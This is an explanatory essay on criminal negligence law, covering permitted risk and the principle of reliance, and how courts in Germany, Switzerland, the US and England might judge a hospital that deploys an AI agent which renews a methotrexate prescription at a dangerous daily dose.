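# When a deployer may rely on an AI agent: permitted risk and justified reliance in criminal law

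## Criminal negligence and the deployer's question

Criminal negligence means unintentionally causing a punishable harm through a culpable lack of care. The usual example is a driver who glances at a phone and hits a cyclist. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps and acts on the world through software or machinery, without a person approving each step. Whoever deploys one gives up checking everything it does, because that would take about as much work as doing the task by hand. If the agent then injures someone, a criminal court has to decide whether the deployer was careless to trust it. German and Swiss law contain two doctrines that bear on this question, permitted risk and the principle of reliance, and both build on the ordinary rules of negligence.

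### A wrong dose

Suppose a hospital pharmacy lets an AI agent renew repeat prescriptions. For each patient, the agent reads the record, compares the old prescription with the latest blood results, writes the renewal and sends it to a machine that packs the tablets. No pharmacist approves individual renewals. One patient has rheumatoid arthritis and takes methotrexate, which should be taken once a week and is poisonous if taken daily. The agent renews it as a daily dose, and the patient follows the label and ends up in intensive care.

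The hospital is the deployer, the person or organisation that puts an AI agent to work for its own purposes. The developer is the company that built and supplied the agent. The hospital's chief pharmacist chose the agent and gave it this job, and in Germany the criminal case on the deployer's side would be against her. *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (Gless, Silverman and Weigend, 2016) explains that German law has no criminal punishment for organisations, only an administrative fine. Swiss courts can fine an enterprise up to five million francs, but only if its poor organisation prevents the offence from being traced to an individual. American federal law goes further and holds a corporation liable for crimes that its staff commit in the course of their work and for its benefit.

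Nobody can prosecute the agent itself. German law ties punishment to blame, and the Federal Court of Justice held in 1952 that adults deserve blame because they can choose between right and wrong. Gless and colleagues argue that a machine has no such capacity for moral choice. Punishment would also not work on a machine. It owns nothing, so a human would pay the fine, and destroying it would resemble a death penalty only if it had a will to live. They were writing about the robots of 2016 and expected that the answer might change one day. Agents built on today's language models can discuss guilt and punishment, which makes the claim that machines lack a capacity for moral choice less secure than it was.

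The legal position has not changed. Thomas Weigend, in the volume by Gless and Whalen-Bridge (2024), *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law*, still called the punishment of robots "neither conceptually coherent nor practically feasible" at present. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper on agents that hire people to commit crimes, reaches the same result for the UK, where the law treats AI as software or property, without legal personhood or a guilty mind. Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder, whom Weigend discusses, disagree. They would let criminal responsibility depend on whether society has come to expect machines to obey its norms. That is a forecast, so it does not help a court that must decide a poisoned patient's case now.

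### The elements of negligence

Section 222 of the German Criminal Code punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison or a fine, and Section 229 punishes negligent bodily harm with up to three years or a fine. The code does not define negligence, so courts and scholars have had to. Article 12(3) of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) does define it. A person is negligent if, through a culpable lack of care, he fails to consider the consequences of his conduct or disregards them. The lack of care is culpable if he does not exercise the care that the circumstances require and that is "commensurate with his personal capabilities". In both countries, a crime requires intent unless a provision expressly punishes negligence.

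A prosecutor would begin with the harm, which both German offences require. If a nurse had noticed the daily dose in time to prevent it, the chief pharmacist would have committed neither offence, however careless she had been. Nor would she be guilty of an attempt, because an attempt requires intent.

The next question is causation. If the deployer had not put the agent to work, the patient would not have received this prescription, and German courts treat every such necessary condition as a cause. That test covers far too many people, so lawyers narrow it by asking whether the harm is still the defendant's doing. Gless and colleagues give the example of a careless driver whose victim dies in hospital because somebody else sets fire to the building. The death is then attributed to the arsonist rather than the driver. A defence lawyer might argue that the agent's role is like the arsonist's.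 Gless and colleagues resist this, partly because an apparent quirk of the machine may result from somebody's careless programming, and partly because it would open a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly bear responsibility.

Most of the argument in a real case would concern the duty of care, meaning the precautions that the law requires of a person in a given situation. Kızılırmak (2025), in *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence*, points out that section 222 has to mean that people must take the care their specific situation calls for, since nobody could be sure of obeying a rule that simply prohibited causing another's death. The standard is what a conscientious member of the defendant's profession would do in the same situation, without the benefit of hindsight. Statutes, technical standards, medical protocols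 and unwritten professional custom all help to establish this.

Special knowledge raises the standard. Kızılırmak gives the example of a doctor who recognises an allergy that the usual procedure does not cover. On the prevailing view, the doctor must use that knowledge, even though a colleague without it would have done nothing wrong. A chief pharmacist who happened to know that this agent confuses weekly and daily doses would likewise have to use that knowledge.

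The harm must also have been foreseeable to the conscientious professional. German courts make this easier for the prosecution to prove by requiring only that the final result was foreseeable. The intermediate steps need not have been, except where the chain of events was so unusual that nobody could have expected it.

The harm must also have been avoidable. Gless and colleagues give the example of a train driver who sees a child on the tracks but cannot stop in time. This requirement applies even if the defendant was careless. Suppose the chief pharmacist carelessly failed to test the agent, but any reasonable test would have missed this error. Proper care would not have saved the patient, so she cannot be convicted.

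The court must still decide whether the defendant is personally to blame, which depends on whether she, with her own knowledge and abilities, could have met the standard and foreseen the result. Scholars disagree about whether this question is a separate stage or part of the duty of care, but Kızılırmak finds that it makes almost no practical difference. The question seldom helps defendants. Courts tend to infer the personal failing from the objective one, and a defendant who pleads inability exposes herself to the charge of negligent undertaking, which is taking on a task that one lacks the ability to handle safely. A chief pharmacist who says that she never understood the agent would have to explain why she put it in charge of prescriptions.

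The line between negligence and intent also matters to anyone who deploys a system with a known error rate. Under Article 12(2) of the Swiss code, a person who regards the harm as possible and accepts it acts wilfully. German lawyers draw a similar line, treating a person who sees the danger but seriously trusts that nothing will happen as consciously negligent. So a chief pharmacist who has read the error statistics and believes that her patients will be safe is at most negligent, while one who reads them and resigns herself to a few poisonings risks a charge of intentional harm. Kızılırmak concedes that the two are not always easy to tell apart.

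### How careless is careless enough

In Germany, carelessness that makes a person liable to pay damages is generally enough for a criminal conviction too. Kızılırmak describes the criminal duty of care as close to the civil one and reports the view that it should never be stricter. The criminal court must also decide whether the defendant is personally to blame. German law does have a heightened form of negligence, *Leichtfertigkeit*, which is roughly the gross negligence of civil law judged by the defendant's own abilities, but it matters only for offences whose wording requires it. Sections 222 and 229 do not require it, so the chief pharmacist can be convicted under them for an ordinary slip.

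American law requires more. The *Model Penal Code*, a model statute that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, distinguishes two kinds of fault below knowledge. A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". A negligent person should have been aware of such a risk and was not. Both require a "gross deviation" from the conduct one could expect, which distinguishes criminal negligence from civil negligence. The law textbook Open Casebook describes a "plus factor" that makes the conduct more culpable than simple carelessness.

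The jury largely decides how much worse than ordinary negligence the conduct must be. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206*, jurors must weigh the nature and degree of the risk, the defendant's purpose, the circumstances she knew of and how far she fell below ordinary care, and then decide whether her behaviour deserves condemnation. Under the model statute, even gross negligence is not enough for manslaughter. According to the textbook chapter *Criminal Homicide*, its drafters thought that nobody should be convicted of so serious an offence without subjective fault, such as a conscious disregard of the risk. New Jersey Courts' model jury instruction *Reckless Manslaughter* accordingly requires that the defendant was aware of the risk of death. Someone who carelessly kills without noticing the risk can still be guilty of negligent homicide, a lesser crime.

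English law is narrower again. The leading case on its offence of gross negligence manslaughter, *R v Adomako* (1994), concerned an anaesthetist who failed to notice for several minutes that a patient's oxygen tube had come loose. The House of Lords upheld his conviction and left it to the jury to decide whether a breach of duty was bad enough to count as a crime. Later decisions added that the breach must have created a serious and obvious risk of death that a reasonable person would have foreseen at the time. In *R v Rose* (2017), an optometrist had failed to examine the back of a boy's eyes, where she would have seen signs of the condition that later killed him. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction because the risk of death was not obvious from what she actually knew, and what she would have learned from a proper examination could not be taken into account.

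A civil claim requires only a breach of ordinary care that caused damage, proved on the balance of probabilities. If the methotrexate patient survives, the gap between civil and criminal liability is wider still, because England has no general offence of negligently injuring someone. In Germany the chief pharmacist could still be prosecuted under section 229, whereas in England the case could lead only to a lawsuit against her hospital or, at most, a regulatory charge.

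### Foreseeable in general, unforeseeable in particular

AI agents complicate foreseeability more than any other element of criminal negligence. The chief pharmacist knows, as everybody does, that a system which has learned from data will get some prescriptions wrong, but she doesn't know which ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the pharmacy renews 200 prescriptions a day and the agent gets one in 20,000 dangerously wrong. Over a year's 73,000 renewals, it would make between three and four dangerous errors on average, and the chance of a year without any would be below 3 per cent. Yet the chance that this one renewal would go wrong was 0.005 per cent. The accident was therefore close to certain if described as a patient receiving a dangerous dose, but very improbable if described as this patient receiving methotrexate daily.

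Gless and colleagues identify two opposite conclusions. The first is that the humans behind the machine are never negligent, because it acted on its own in a way nobody could predict. They counter this with the example of a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage. He cannot defend himself by saying that tigers are wild animals that cannot be controlled, since that is why he had to keep the cage shut. The second conclusion is that anyone who releases a learning machine can foresee all the harm it might do and is liable for all of it. This amounts to strict liability, or liability without fault, in a branch of law that is supposed to punish only fault.

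Normally, a person who can foresee that an act will harm others must refrain from it. If general foreseeability were enough, the chief pharmacist would have been negligent on the day she switched the agent on, even if it made half as many mistakes as the tired staff it replaced. The same would be true of every other deployer.

Kızılırmak tries to narrow the problem by asking which risks are typical of a system. In his version of the tiger example, the animal may well attack a few passers-by, but it will not cause a plague or transfer personal data. A self-driving car may foreseeably hit someone, even if nobody foresaw that it would fail to tell a white truck from a bright sky, but its software would not foreseeably break into a bank's computers. The list of typical risks grows with experience. When a robot vacuum cleaner in South Korea sucked up the hair of a woman asleep on the floor in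 2015, its makers perhaps had an excuse that they would not have today. Kızılırmak therefore warns of hindsight bias, because an accident looks more predictable after it has happened than it was before.

This test sensibly excludes freak accidents, but it does not help the chief pharmacist. A wrong dose is the most typical failure of an agent that writes prescriptions, so under this test the poisoning was foreseeable and the pharmacist should have refrained from deploying the agent. Some German scholars hold instead that a general sense of danger is not enough, at least for conscious negligence, and that the defendant must have had a specific risk in mind. That rule is no better for learning systems, because it would excuse nearly everyone, including a deployer who never tested anything.

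The same difficulty arises at a later stage under the American and English standards. A chief pharmacist who has read the agent's error rate is aware of the risk, so liability under the *Model Penal Code* depends on whether the risk was substantial and unjustifiable and whether running it was a gross deviation. The English test tends to focus on the particular error. After *Rose*, a deployer who did not look at the renewals, and so never saw the daily dose, could argue that she was never presented with an obvious risk of death.

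One could also accept the harsh result temporarily. The opening chapter of Gless and Whalen-Bridge considers treating it as criminally negligent merely to expose people to a somewhat unpredictable robot when such machines first reach the market. For the long run, it supports strict licensing and civil compensation instead of punishing people just for developing and selling machines that learn.

Foreseeability cannot separate careful deployers from careless ones, because both can foresee the general risk and neither can foresee the particular error. The distinction has to rest on the duty of care, and there are two established ways to draw it. The first is permitted risk, a danger that a person may lawfully create, so that harm resulting from it is not negligent. This would clear the chief pharmacist if the agent's remaining errors were such a danger. The second is the principle of reliance,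 which allows a person to assume that others will act with due care unless there are concrete signs to the contrary. This would clear her if the agent, or the people who built it, counted among those others.

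## Permitted risk and how its limits are set

If people had to avoid every activity that would foreseeably hurt someone, nobody could run a railway. A Munich appeal court reportedly held in 1861 that railways were unlawful because of their dangers, though Kızılırmak could not confirm the report. Within a few decades that position had become untenable. Mines and factories exposed more and more workers to serious danger, and in the last quarter of the nineteenth century the Reichsgericht, then Germany's highest court, heard many cases of negligent killing and injury in plants without proper protective equipment. Judges needed a way to convict owners who saved money on safety without convicting every owner whose machines hurt somebody.

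Carl Ludwig von Bar observed in 1871 that some dangerous businesses are indispensable, and that we can predict from statistics that they will injure and kill a certain number of people over time. Alexander Löffler proposed in 1895 that the law should allow such risks when the public interest outweighs them. Karl Binding developed the concept of permitted risk in 1919, arguing that nobody deserves blame for running a risk that can be avoided only by giving up a useful activity altogether. Hans Welzel added in 1939 that a law that tried to remove every risk would turn life into a museum.

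Under the doctrine of permitted risk, the first questions are whether an activity is useful and whether its benefit can be had without the danger. If it is useful but the benefit cannot be had without the danger, whoever carries on the activity must reduce the danger as far as can reasonably be expected. A person who creates only the residual risk that remains is not negligent, even if someone dies as a result. For example, if a chemical plant follows every safety regulation and still has a fatal accident, its managers have not committed a crime.

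The usual view is that the permission covers the injury as well as the activity, because otherwise the law would let people drive and then punish them for accidents that careful driving cannot prevent. The Turkish scholar Ünver objects that this permits the injury itself. Wolfgang Mitsch would acquit a driver who keeps to the speed limit and hits a pedestrian, even if the driver thought it likely that someone would step into the road. But Günter Stratenwerth had written decades earlier that nobody would call it permissible to kill a pedestrian merely because the accident was unavoidable.

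The permission also never covers a risk that one could easily have avoided. A manufacturer who knows of a danger and cannot avert it must, in principle, keep the product off the market. Once the product is on sale, the manufacturer has to follow advances in science, watch for accidents and recall the product if necessary. Permitted risk protects only against punishment, so the victim can still claim compensation where civil law imposes strict liability.

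### Who sets the limit

Kızılırmak treats the choice of permitted activities as a political decision for the legislature, which has options between full permission and criminal punishment. It can leave a risk unpunished but make the person who caused the damage pay for it, as German law does with negligent damage to property. It can also prohibit a risk and enforce the prohibition with an administrative fine instead of a criminal penalty.

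In 1978 the German Federal Constitutional Court considered whether the legislation on licensing nuclear power plants was constitutional. The court acknowledged that nobody could entirely rule out a catastrophic accident, but held that the residual risk was acceptable if one was practically impossible by the current state of science and technology, and that all citizens had to share this burden. Under this arrangement, the legislature allows the technology and sets a general standard, an authority applies the standard to each plant, and the courts check the result.

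A licence covers a business only as operated under particular conditions, and many activities need no licence. If no authority has to approve the pharmacy's agent, the criminal court must set the limit of permitted risk itself, after the accident. Mitsch considers it unresolved whether the criteria should come from the legislature or from the lawyers who apply the law. Slovakia is one of the few countries with a provision on the matter. Its penal code exempts socially beneficial work in production and research that follows the current state of knowledge, unless the benefit could be achieved without the risk or is evidently out of proportion to it.

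Technical standards help courts fill the gap. Fateh-Moghadam (2019), in *Innovationsverantwortung im Strafrecht*, suggests that people can use standards set by statute or by industry associations to learn what care the law requires of them. He found few binding standards for AI development at the time, but a developer could be careless without breaching one. He reports three typical mistakes: modelling the problem wrongly, choosing unsuitable training data and evaluating the system's safety badly.

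Kızılırmak treats compliance with a standard as an indicator of due care, but holds that the judge must still assess the risk independently. For example, the rules of football exist largely to keep the game orderly, so a foul that injures an opponent is not automatically a crime. For new technology, engineers have not yet agreed on rules that a court could apply. Kızılırmak would therefore measure developers against the latest state of science and technology, which is more demanding and changes faster than such rules.

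Some scholars have tried to make the weighing depend less on intuition. In 1975 Bernd Schünemann proposed a scale on which the more socially important an activity is, the more risk is tolerable. Luxuries, such as walking a predator in public, are at the bottom and are negligent unless made completely safe. Common activities such as walking a dog may carry a small risk, useful ones such as motor traffic a moderate risk, and essential ones such as railways a larger risk. In 2023 Schömig combined a similar scale with the probability and extent of the harm, partly to stop judges without technical training from overestimating new risks.

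Kızılırmak adapts Schömig's scheme for AI, and his version can be applied to the pharmacy. Renewing prescriptions is socially useful, but a severe overdose is a grave harm. If tests show that such overdoses are rare, the risk counts as high and increased care is required, "as much as possible". If nobody knows how often they happen, the risk counts as unacceptable and the activity is prohibited unless the risk can be lowered. So a hospital that has not tested its agent may be acting unlawfully by using the same software that a better-informed hospital is allowed to use.

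### A separate rule or another name for due care

German scholars agree that a person who stays within a permitted risk goes unpunished, but they agree on little else about the concept. On the prevailing view, permitted risk merely marks where the duty of care ends. Maiwald calls it a formal description of the care a person must take, and Kienapfel calls it a concluding statement that does not help in reaching the conclusion. On this view, a court that calls a risk permitted has only stated its result and must still give reasons for it.

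Others place the doctrine in the rules on attribution, under which a harm is the defendant's doing only if she created a forbidden risk and that risk led to the harm. In practice, this placement makes little difference to a negligence case. An older view treats permitted risk as a justification, like self-defence. But people generally may not defend themselves against a justified attack, and Gless and colleagues point out how hard it would be to tell the victim of an out-of-control car that the harm done to him was justified. This view also implies, oddly, that someone can breach the duty of care and yet stay within the permitted risk.

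The dispute matters most to a chief pharmacist who has resigned herself to a few poisonings and so could be charged with intentional harm. Permitted risk protects her if it limits what every offence forbids, as Stratenwerth and others believe, but it may not if it is only a measure of carefulness. Urs Kindhäuser argues that a person who could avoid a harm, recognises it as probable and causes it anyway always breaches their duty.

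The first view seems better, at least for a deployer who does not want anyone to be hurt. Two chief pharmacists who run the same agent with the same safeguards create the same danger, so it would be strange to convict one of them only because he took the statistics seriously while the other assumed nothing would go wrong. Welzel already worried that clever criminals would use permitted risk as a cover, and the protection does not extend to someone who deploys an agent in order to poison a patient.

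### Permitted risk for systems that learn

Gless and colleagues applied these ideas to self-driving cars by comparing them with ordinary ones. In 2014, 3,377 people died in traffic accidents in Germany, mostly because of human failure. If self-driving cars reduced the number of accidents, it would seem unfair to hold their makers and owners criminally responsible for all the harm the cars still caused. The threat of punishment would also force the cars off the market, and the safety benefit would be lost.

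They therefore proposed to relax the rule that one must not expose others to risks one cannot control. For at least some robots, it would be enough to use the best available knowledge and technology in building, testing and monitoring them. If such a robot still hurt someone, the injured person would be the victim of a risk that society had accepted. However, a producer would have to withdraw a new car that occasionally malfunctions if it could neither find an outside cause nor fix the fault by reprogramming. Robots of little social value, such as toys, would have to meet a higher standard.

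Fateh-Moghadam defends the same boundary against the idea of making people criminally liable for any harm their AI systems cause, even without fault. He argues that punishment responds to someone who has failed to meet a legal expectation, which a person acting lawfully has not done. The prosecution must therefore identify a forbidden risk. For a deployer, that risk may lie in delegating the task at all. Fateh-Moghadam thinks the legislature could settle some of these cases in advance by prohibiting the delegation of particular decisions, such as those about life and death.

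None of this tells the chief pharmacist how safe her agent has to be. Milan Schäfer's doctoral thesis, published in 2024, gives a more measurable answer, which Schiemann (2025), in *Milan Schäfer*, sets out in a review of the book. Where the law already prohibits a system, using it is negligent. Schäfer's example is a car that can drive itself everywhere without a human. In the absence of a prohibition, the court has to balance the interests at stake, and foreseeability is only one indication of negligence. Selling or using the system is not negligent if it meets all of these conditions:

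- In extensive and suitable tests, its error rate is lower than that of humans or, exceptionally, the same.
- Its error rate is also lower than or equal to that of any technical alternative that makes fewer errors than humans.
- Its developers took all reasonable measures to reduce the risk.

As an exception, it is negligent to use the system without having a qualified person check and approve every decision if such checks could sensibly be done, are reasonable to ask for, and would make the system safer.

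Schäfer rejects a stricter rule because it would prohibit even systems that do a job better than people and that human checking would not make safer. A law meant to protect people would then expose them to more danger. His book is mainly about manufacturers, so a court would have to extend the test to a chief pharmacist who bought her agent from someone else. The extension seems natural because she chooses between the same alternatives, though she will know less about how the developers worked.

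Any test of this kind faces what Kızılırmak calls the development risk paradox. People most need to know whether a risk is permitted when a technology is new, but that is when the data are poorest. We assume for now that good tests exist.

### Four errors against two

Suppose pharmacists make 4 serious errors in every 10,000 renewals and the agent makes 2. At 73,000 renewals a year, that is about 29 errors by the pharmacists and 15 by the agent. The agent passes the comparison with humans, but it must also do at least as well as any simpler technology that beats the pharmacists. If an ordinary program that copies the old prescription and flags abnormal blood results makes only 1 error in 10,000, the hospital should use that program.

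Now suppose that a quarter of the agent's errors are tenfold overdoses, a mistake no pharmacist would make. That is one renewal in 20,000, the same rate of dangerous errors as in the earlier example. Schiemann's summary of the test is based only on the number of errors, but taking their severity into account can reverse the result here. Suppose an ordinary serious error kills one patient in 100 and a tenfold overdose kills one in ten. These figures, like all the others in the example, are invented for illustration.

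| Per million renewals | Pharmacists | Agent | Agent with dose check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary serious errors | 400 | 150 | 150 |
| Tenfold overdoses | 0 | 50 | 5 |
| Expected deaths | 4 | 6.5 | 2 |

The agent makes half as many errors as the pharmacists but causes more deaths. At these error rates, it is safer than they are only if a tenfold overdose is less than five times as deadly as an ordinary error.

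A court should therefore read "error rate" as a measure of expected harm. This reading fits the criteria that Kızılırmak collects for permitted risk, which include the severity of the damage and whether it is reversible. It also fits the EU's 2024 regulation on AI, which defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm.

The last column of the table assumes that ordinary software compares each new dose with the old one and sends any large increase to a pharmacist. The hospital can do this because the agent is renewing an existing prescription. If the check catches 90% of tenfold overdoses, expected deaths fall to half the pharmacists' level. It would probably have caught the methotrexate error too, since taking a weekly dose every day means taking seven times as much.

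A check like that takes only a few lines of software and affects only a few renewals. A chief pharmacist who left it out would have trouble calling the overdoses a residual risk, however good the agent's overall record was. The requirement of reasonable risk reduction matters most in cases like this. The comparison with humans shows whether the agent is good enough to consider, but it does not justify leaving in place a danger that could have been removed so easily.

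### Who bears the remaining risk

Even if fewer patients die overall, some may be worse off than before. Kızılırmak gives the example of a car whose collision software favours its occupants over pedestrians. The occupants gain, while people who walk to work every day are in more danger than they used to be.

The same thing could happen in the pharmacy. Suppose that one renewal in ten is for a drug with an unusual dosing schedule, such as methotrexate, and that the agent makes errors only with these drugs. The pharmacists' errors were spread evenly across all renewals, so these patients used to face 4 errors per 10,000 renewals. The agent makes 2 errors per 1,000 of their renewals, or 20 per 10,000. Their risk is now five times as high, even though the total number of errors has halved.

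When everyone faces the same odds and nobody knows in advance who will be harmed, there is a good argument that better odds benefit everyone. That argument does not work for the methotrexate patients, whom the pharmacy can find in its records. Gunnar Duttge, one of the scholars Kızılırmak discusses, objects more broadly to weighing interests on utilitarian grounds when lives are at stake.

Here too the hospital can address the problem by having the pharmacists keep the drugs with unusual schedules and letting the agent handle the rest. There will then be only 0.4 errors per 10,000 renewals, and no group will be worse off. Once the chief pharmacist knows where the errors cluster, it is no longer reasonable to let the agent handle everything just because its average is good. The objection is strongest where the work can't be divided this way. Schäfer's test, at least in Schiemann's account,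 contains no rule for that case, and a court would have to decide how much extra risk a minority can be required to bear for the benefit of the others.

Whether the people at risk had a choice also matters. Kızılırmak reports the view that the permitted risk should be minimal for people who have nothing to do with the system and may be higher for those who knowingly accept it. Patients fall between these groups, because they gain from quick prescription renewals but many will not know that an AI agent wrote theirs. The hospital could tell them and offer a pharmacist instead. Kızılırmak doubts that consent can solve much of the problem, because AI systems often injure bystanders whom nobody could have asked. One cannot simply presume consent either. For example, hardly anyone who buys a robot vacuum cleaner would agree to have it pull their hair.

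### Errors that no pharmacist would make

Perhaps people have accepted pharmacists' mistakes but not machines' mistakes. Kızılırmak imagines a self-driving bus that fails to recognise a child getting off and closes the door on the child's hand. He does not think society has to tolerate this just because self-driving vehicles prevent accidents elsewhere. In his view, permitted risk covers the typical risks of an activity and is hard to extend to atypical ones.

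Kızılırmak draws on the law of sport. A footballer who injures an opponent while playing by the rules has not been negligent, and some writers would excuse minor fouls too. Permitted risk does not cover a boxer who hits his opponent after the bell. Even in sport, where people have long experience of the risks, the theories do not clearly resolve some cases, such as that of a tennis player who suffers a brain haemorrhage after a ball hits him on the head. With AI, people have had much less time to learn which risks are typical. Kızılırmak concludes that the law should keep permitted risk much narrower for AI for now, especially where people could be killed or injured.

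Whether a tenfold overdose is atypical depends on how one describes the error, so calling it atypical cannot settle the case. A wrong dose is a typical error for a prescribing agent, but no pharmacist in the example would give a tenfold overdose.

The law has also accepted new kinds of fatal risk before. A seat belt occasionally traps someone who would otherwise have escaped from a wrecked car. The German Federal Court of Justice considered this danger in 1979 and found it minor compared with the overwhelming benefits, and long-term data supported that finding. If the law forbade risks just because they were unfamiliar, it would have to accept more deaths from familiar causes to avoid a smaller number from unfamiliar ones.

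Public acceptance is an unreliable guide to which risks should be permitted. Kızılırmak acknowledges that many people fear flying more than driving, though flying is safer, because they have no control over the plane. He cites the argument that if people judged risks rationally, they would accept a new technology that is likely to cause less harm. In 2016, Gless and colleagues did not yet count robots among the normal risks of life, like lightning or falling trees, but they expected people to accept self-driving cars as such a risk once they were used to them in everyday traffic. They may be right, but later acceptance would not justify the risk to a patient whom the agent poisons next year. The best justification for that risk is that the alternative to using the agent was worse.

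Still, there are two good reasons to treat unfamiliar errors with more caution. First, the people around a pharmacist are used to human mistakes. A nurse may know which drug names pharmacists confuse but not what to look for in the agent's work. Second, a machine can make many errors at once. Kızılırmak contrasts a chatbot that insulted a single student with another that insulted thousands of users in July 2025. The pharmacists' 29 errors are spread over the year, whereas a faulty update could make the agent overdose every patient on a particular drug in one morning. An average taken before the update would not reflect that risk.

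Both are reasons to require more precautions, such as staff who know the agent's characteristic errors and new tests after each update, before calling the remaining risk permitted. They do not show that an unfamiliar error always means someone committed a crime. The seat belt also had years of data from actual use, which a new agent lacks. Until such data exist, a deployer has a much stronger case if she can show that she specifically looked for rare and severe errors.

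### When refusing the safer system becomes careless

The comparison can also count against a hospital that does not use the agent. If the agent with its dose check causes half as many deaths as the pharmacists, continuing to renew prescriptions by hand exposes patients to an avoidable danger. According to a standard German textbook that Kızılırmak cites, the law may at some point set the maximum permitted risk so low that only the newest technology can meet it. Anyone who does without that technology and causes avoidable harm would then be in breach of duty. Wigger suggests that driving a conventional car could become careless several years after self-driving cars have become normal.

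The duty of care has grown in this way before. After a driver had a medical emergency at the wheel and an accident followed near Aschaffenburg, the prosecutor reportedly said that nobody could expect every safety measure in every vehicle. Manufacturers now build cars that detect when a driver has lost control, sound a warning and move to a safer position. A manufacturer that left this feature out of a new model would find it harder to rely on the prosecutor's remark.

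A hospital that may lawfully use an agent does not have to buy one immediately. Conscientious pharmacists can reasonably disagree about a new system for some time. For procedures such as surgery, Kızılırmak goes further and would prefer conventional methods, even if they cost more, as long as a new system may still have unrecognised risks. AI could assist where that does not add unreasonable risk. Refusing to use an agent becomes careless only when the evidence that it is safer is strong and covers severe errors, it is available at a reasonable cost, and the profession has largely adopted it. It must also be safer for the hospital's own patients, so a children's hospital need not act on results from adults.

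The same reasoning applies to someone who takes a task back from a machine. A driver who overrides the automatic system to avoid a collision has replaced one risk with another. If there is an accident, she may have to show that intervening was consistent with due care or that the car would have crashed anyway.

It would be difficult to prove that a hospital's refusal to use an agent caused a harm. German lawyers discuss this problem using the case of a truck driver who overtook a cyclist too closely. The cyclist was drunk, swerved under the truck and died, and would have died even if the driver had kept the proper distance. On the prevailing view, a court must acquit if there are concrete indications that proper care might not have prevented the harm. Claus Roxin would convict in such doubtful cases if the careless conduct clearly increased the risk, and acquit only if the harm was certain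 to happen anyway. His critics object that this resolves doubts against the defendant and punishes people for creating a danger instead of causing a harm. Kızılırmak finds Roxin's arguments reasonable for AI, because it may be impossible to find out afterwards why an opaque system acted as it did, and under the prevailing view reckless deployers would benefit from the doubt.

Suppose a pharmacist makes an ordinary mistake at a hospital that has refused to use the agent. The agent makes such mistakes too, though less often, so the defence can argue that the patient might have been harmed even if the hospital had used it. An expert could run the patient's record through the agent to see what it prescribes, which may or may not remove the doubt. If a careless hospital's agent instead prescribes a tenfold overdose, the prosecutor can easily answer the same argument by saying that no pharmacist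 would have written that prescription.

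## The principle of reliance between people

Many accidents happen because somebody else was careless, and such carelessness is foreseeable too. A driver with the right of way knows that other drivers sometimes pull out without looking, but if she had to prepare for this every time, she would have to stop at every junction. The principle of reliance lets her drive on unless she can see that another driver is not going to wait. Kızılırmak reports that this principle is widely accepted as a form of permitted risk. It differs from the cases in the last section because the danger comes from another person, who has duties of their own.

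### From mistrust to trust on the road

German courts once took the opposite view. According to Bautista Pizarro's *Das erlaubte Vertrauen im Strafrecht* (2017), the Reichsgericht in the 1920s and early 1930s required drivers to prepare for every danger that ordinary experience gave them reason to expect, and experience showed that people on the road were often thoughtless. In a case reported in 1925, it held that anyone driving through a village had to watch the road and its edges for people, warn those he saw, and slow down or stop if necessary. Lawyers came to call this approach a principle of mistrust. The judges also thought that protecting life mattered more than the wishes of motorists.

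The change began in cases about the right of way. In decisions reported in 1936 and 1937, the same court held that a driver with priority could generally count on others to give way. She had to react only when special circumstances showed that another driver would not, and a merely possible danger was not enough. Driving had by then become an ordinary activity, and there was a general interest in keeping traffic moving.

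After the war, the Federal Court of Justice extended this protection. In July 1954, a joint panel of its civil and criminal judges expected that if drivers with priority had to crawl through every junction in a large city, the constant interruptions would provoke others into overtaking and create new dangers. By the end of the 1950s, the court was applying the principle to all road traffic. Under it, a road user who obeys the rules may count on others not to endanger traffic by breaking them, unless special circumstances suggest otherwise.

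Critics in the 1950s and 1960s blamed the principle of reliance for a rise in accidents, and a draft law discussed in 1963 would have imposed a duty to drive defensively. The legal writer Martin, who thought the principle had limits, replied that such a duty would bring back the principle of mistrust. Both sides appealed to safety but disagreed about how drivers would behave under each rule.

### Operating theatres, building sites and factories

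Surgeons and anaesthetists had a similar dispute about who was responsible for what. According to the BDA (2002), the professional association of German anaesthetists, the two specialist societies settled it in 1964 with an agreement based on a strict division of labour and the principle of reliance. The Federal Court of Justice followed the same approach in two judgments of October 1979. For example, an anaesthetist may rely on the surgeon to coordinate the surgical work properly with the anaesthesia.

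Drivers may rely on one another because constant checking would slow everybody down. In an operating theatre, it would also make the work worse, since a surgeon who kept looking up at the anaesthetist's monitors would pay less attention to the wound and might not understand what she saw.

Bautista Pizarro traces the principle from medicine to building projects and manufacturers' criminal liability, where the same reasoning applies. A bricklayer may build a wall where the structural engineer's drawing shows it without recalculating the load. A manufacturer may assume that customers will use its product correctly if it has told them clearly about the risks.

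In a factory or a software company, however, so many people contribute to a product that it may be impossible to find the one who was careless. Kızılırmak gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients overdoses in the 1980s and killed three of them. Software errors, poor design, weak testing and a poor investigation all played a part, and nobody could afterwards identify a single person to blame. The principle of reliance adds to this problem by giving each contributor a further argument for having left the checking to somebody else.

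People may also rely on others not to commit deliberate crimes. Otherwise nobody could sell kitchen knives or matches. In *Der Vertrauensgrundsatz* (Universität Bonn), Ingeborg Puppe discusses a landlord who had piled up old wallpaper, carpet and wood by the stairs after renovating a house. One night the front door stood open, and an arsonist came in and set fire to the pile. Seven people died. The Stuttgart appeal court refused to put the landlord on trial. It reasoned that the precautions a person must take with a thing depend on how likely others are to misuse it, and that nobody has to store rubbish in a way that won't tempt a pyromaniac.

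### Colleagues and subordinates

Lawyers call the relationship between a surgeon and an anaesthetist a horizontal division of labour. Each has their own training and task, and neither gives the other orders. The surgeon is responsible for the dangers of the operation and the anaesthetist for those of the anaesthesia. Each must still check that what the other tells them is plausible, and anyone who notices an obvious mistake must make sure it is corrected, whichever field it is in.

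Relative expertise also matters. The medical lawyer Erwin Deutsch cites a 1993 decision of the Cologne appeal court on a doctor in private practice who trusted the diagnosis of a hospital with better staff and equipment. It would make little sense to expect the doctor to catch the hospital's errors.

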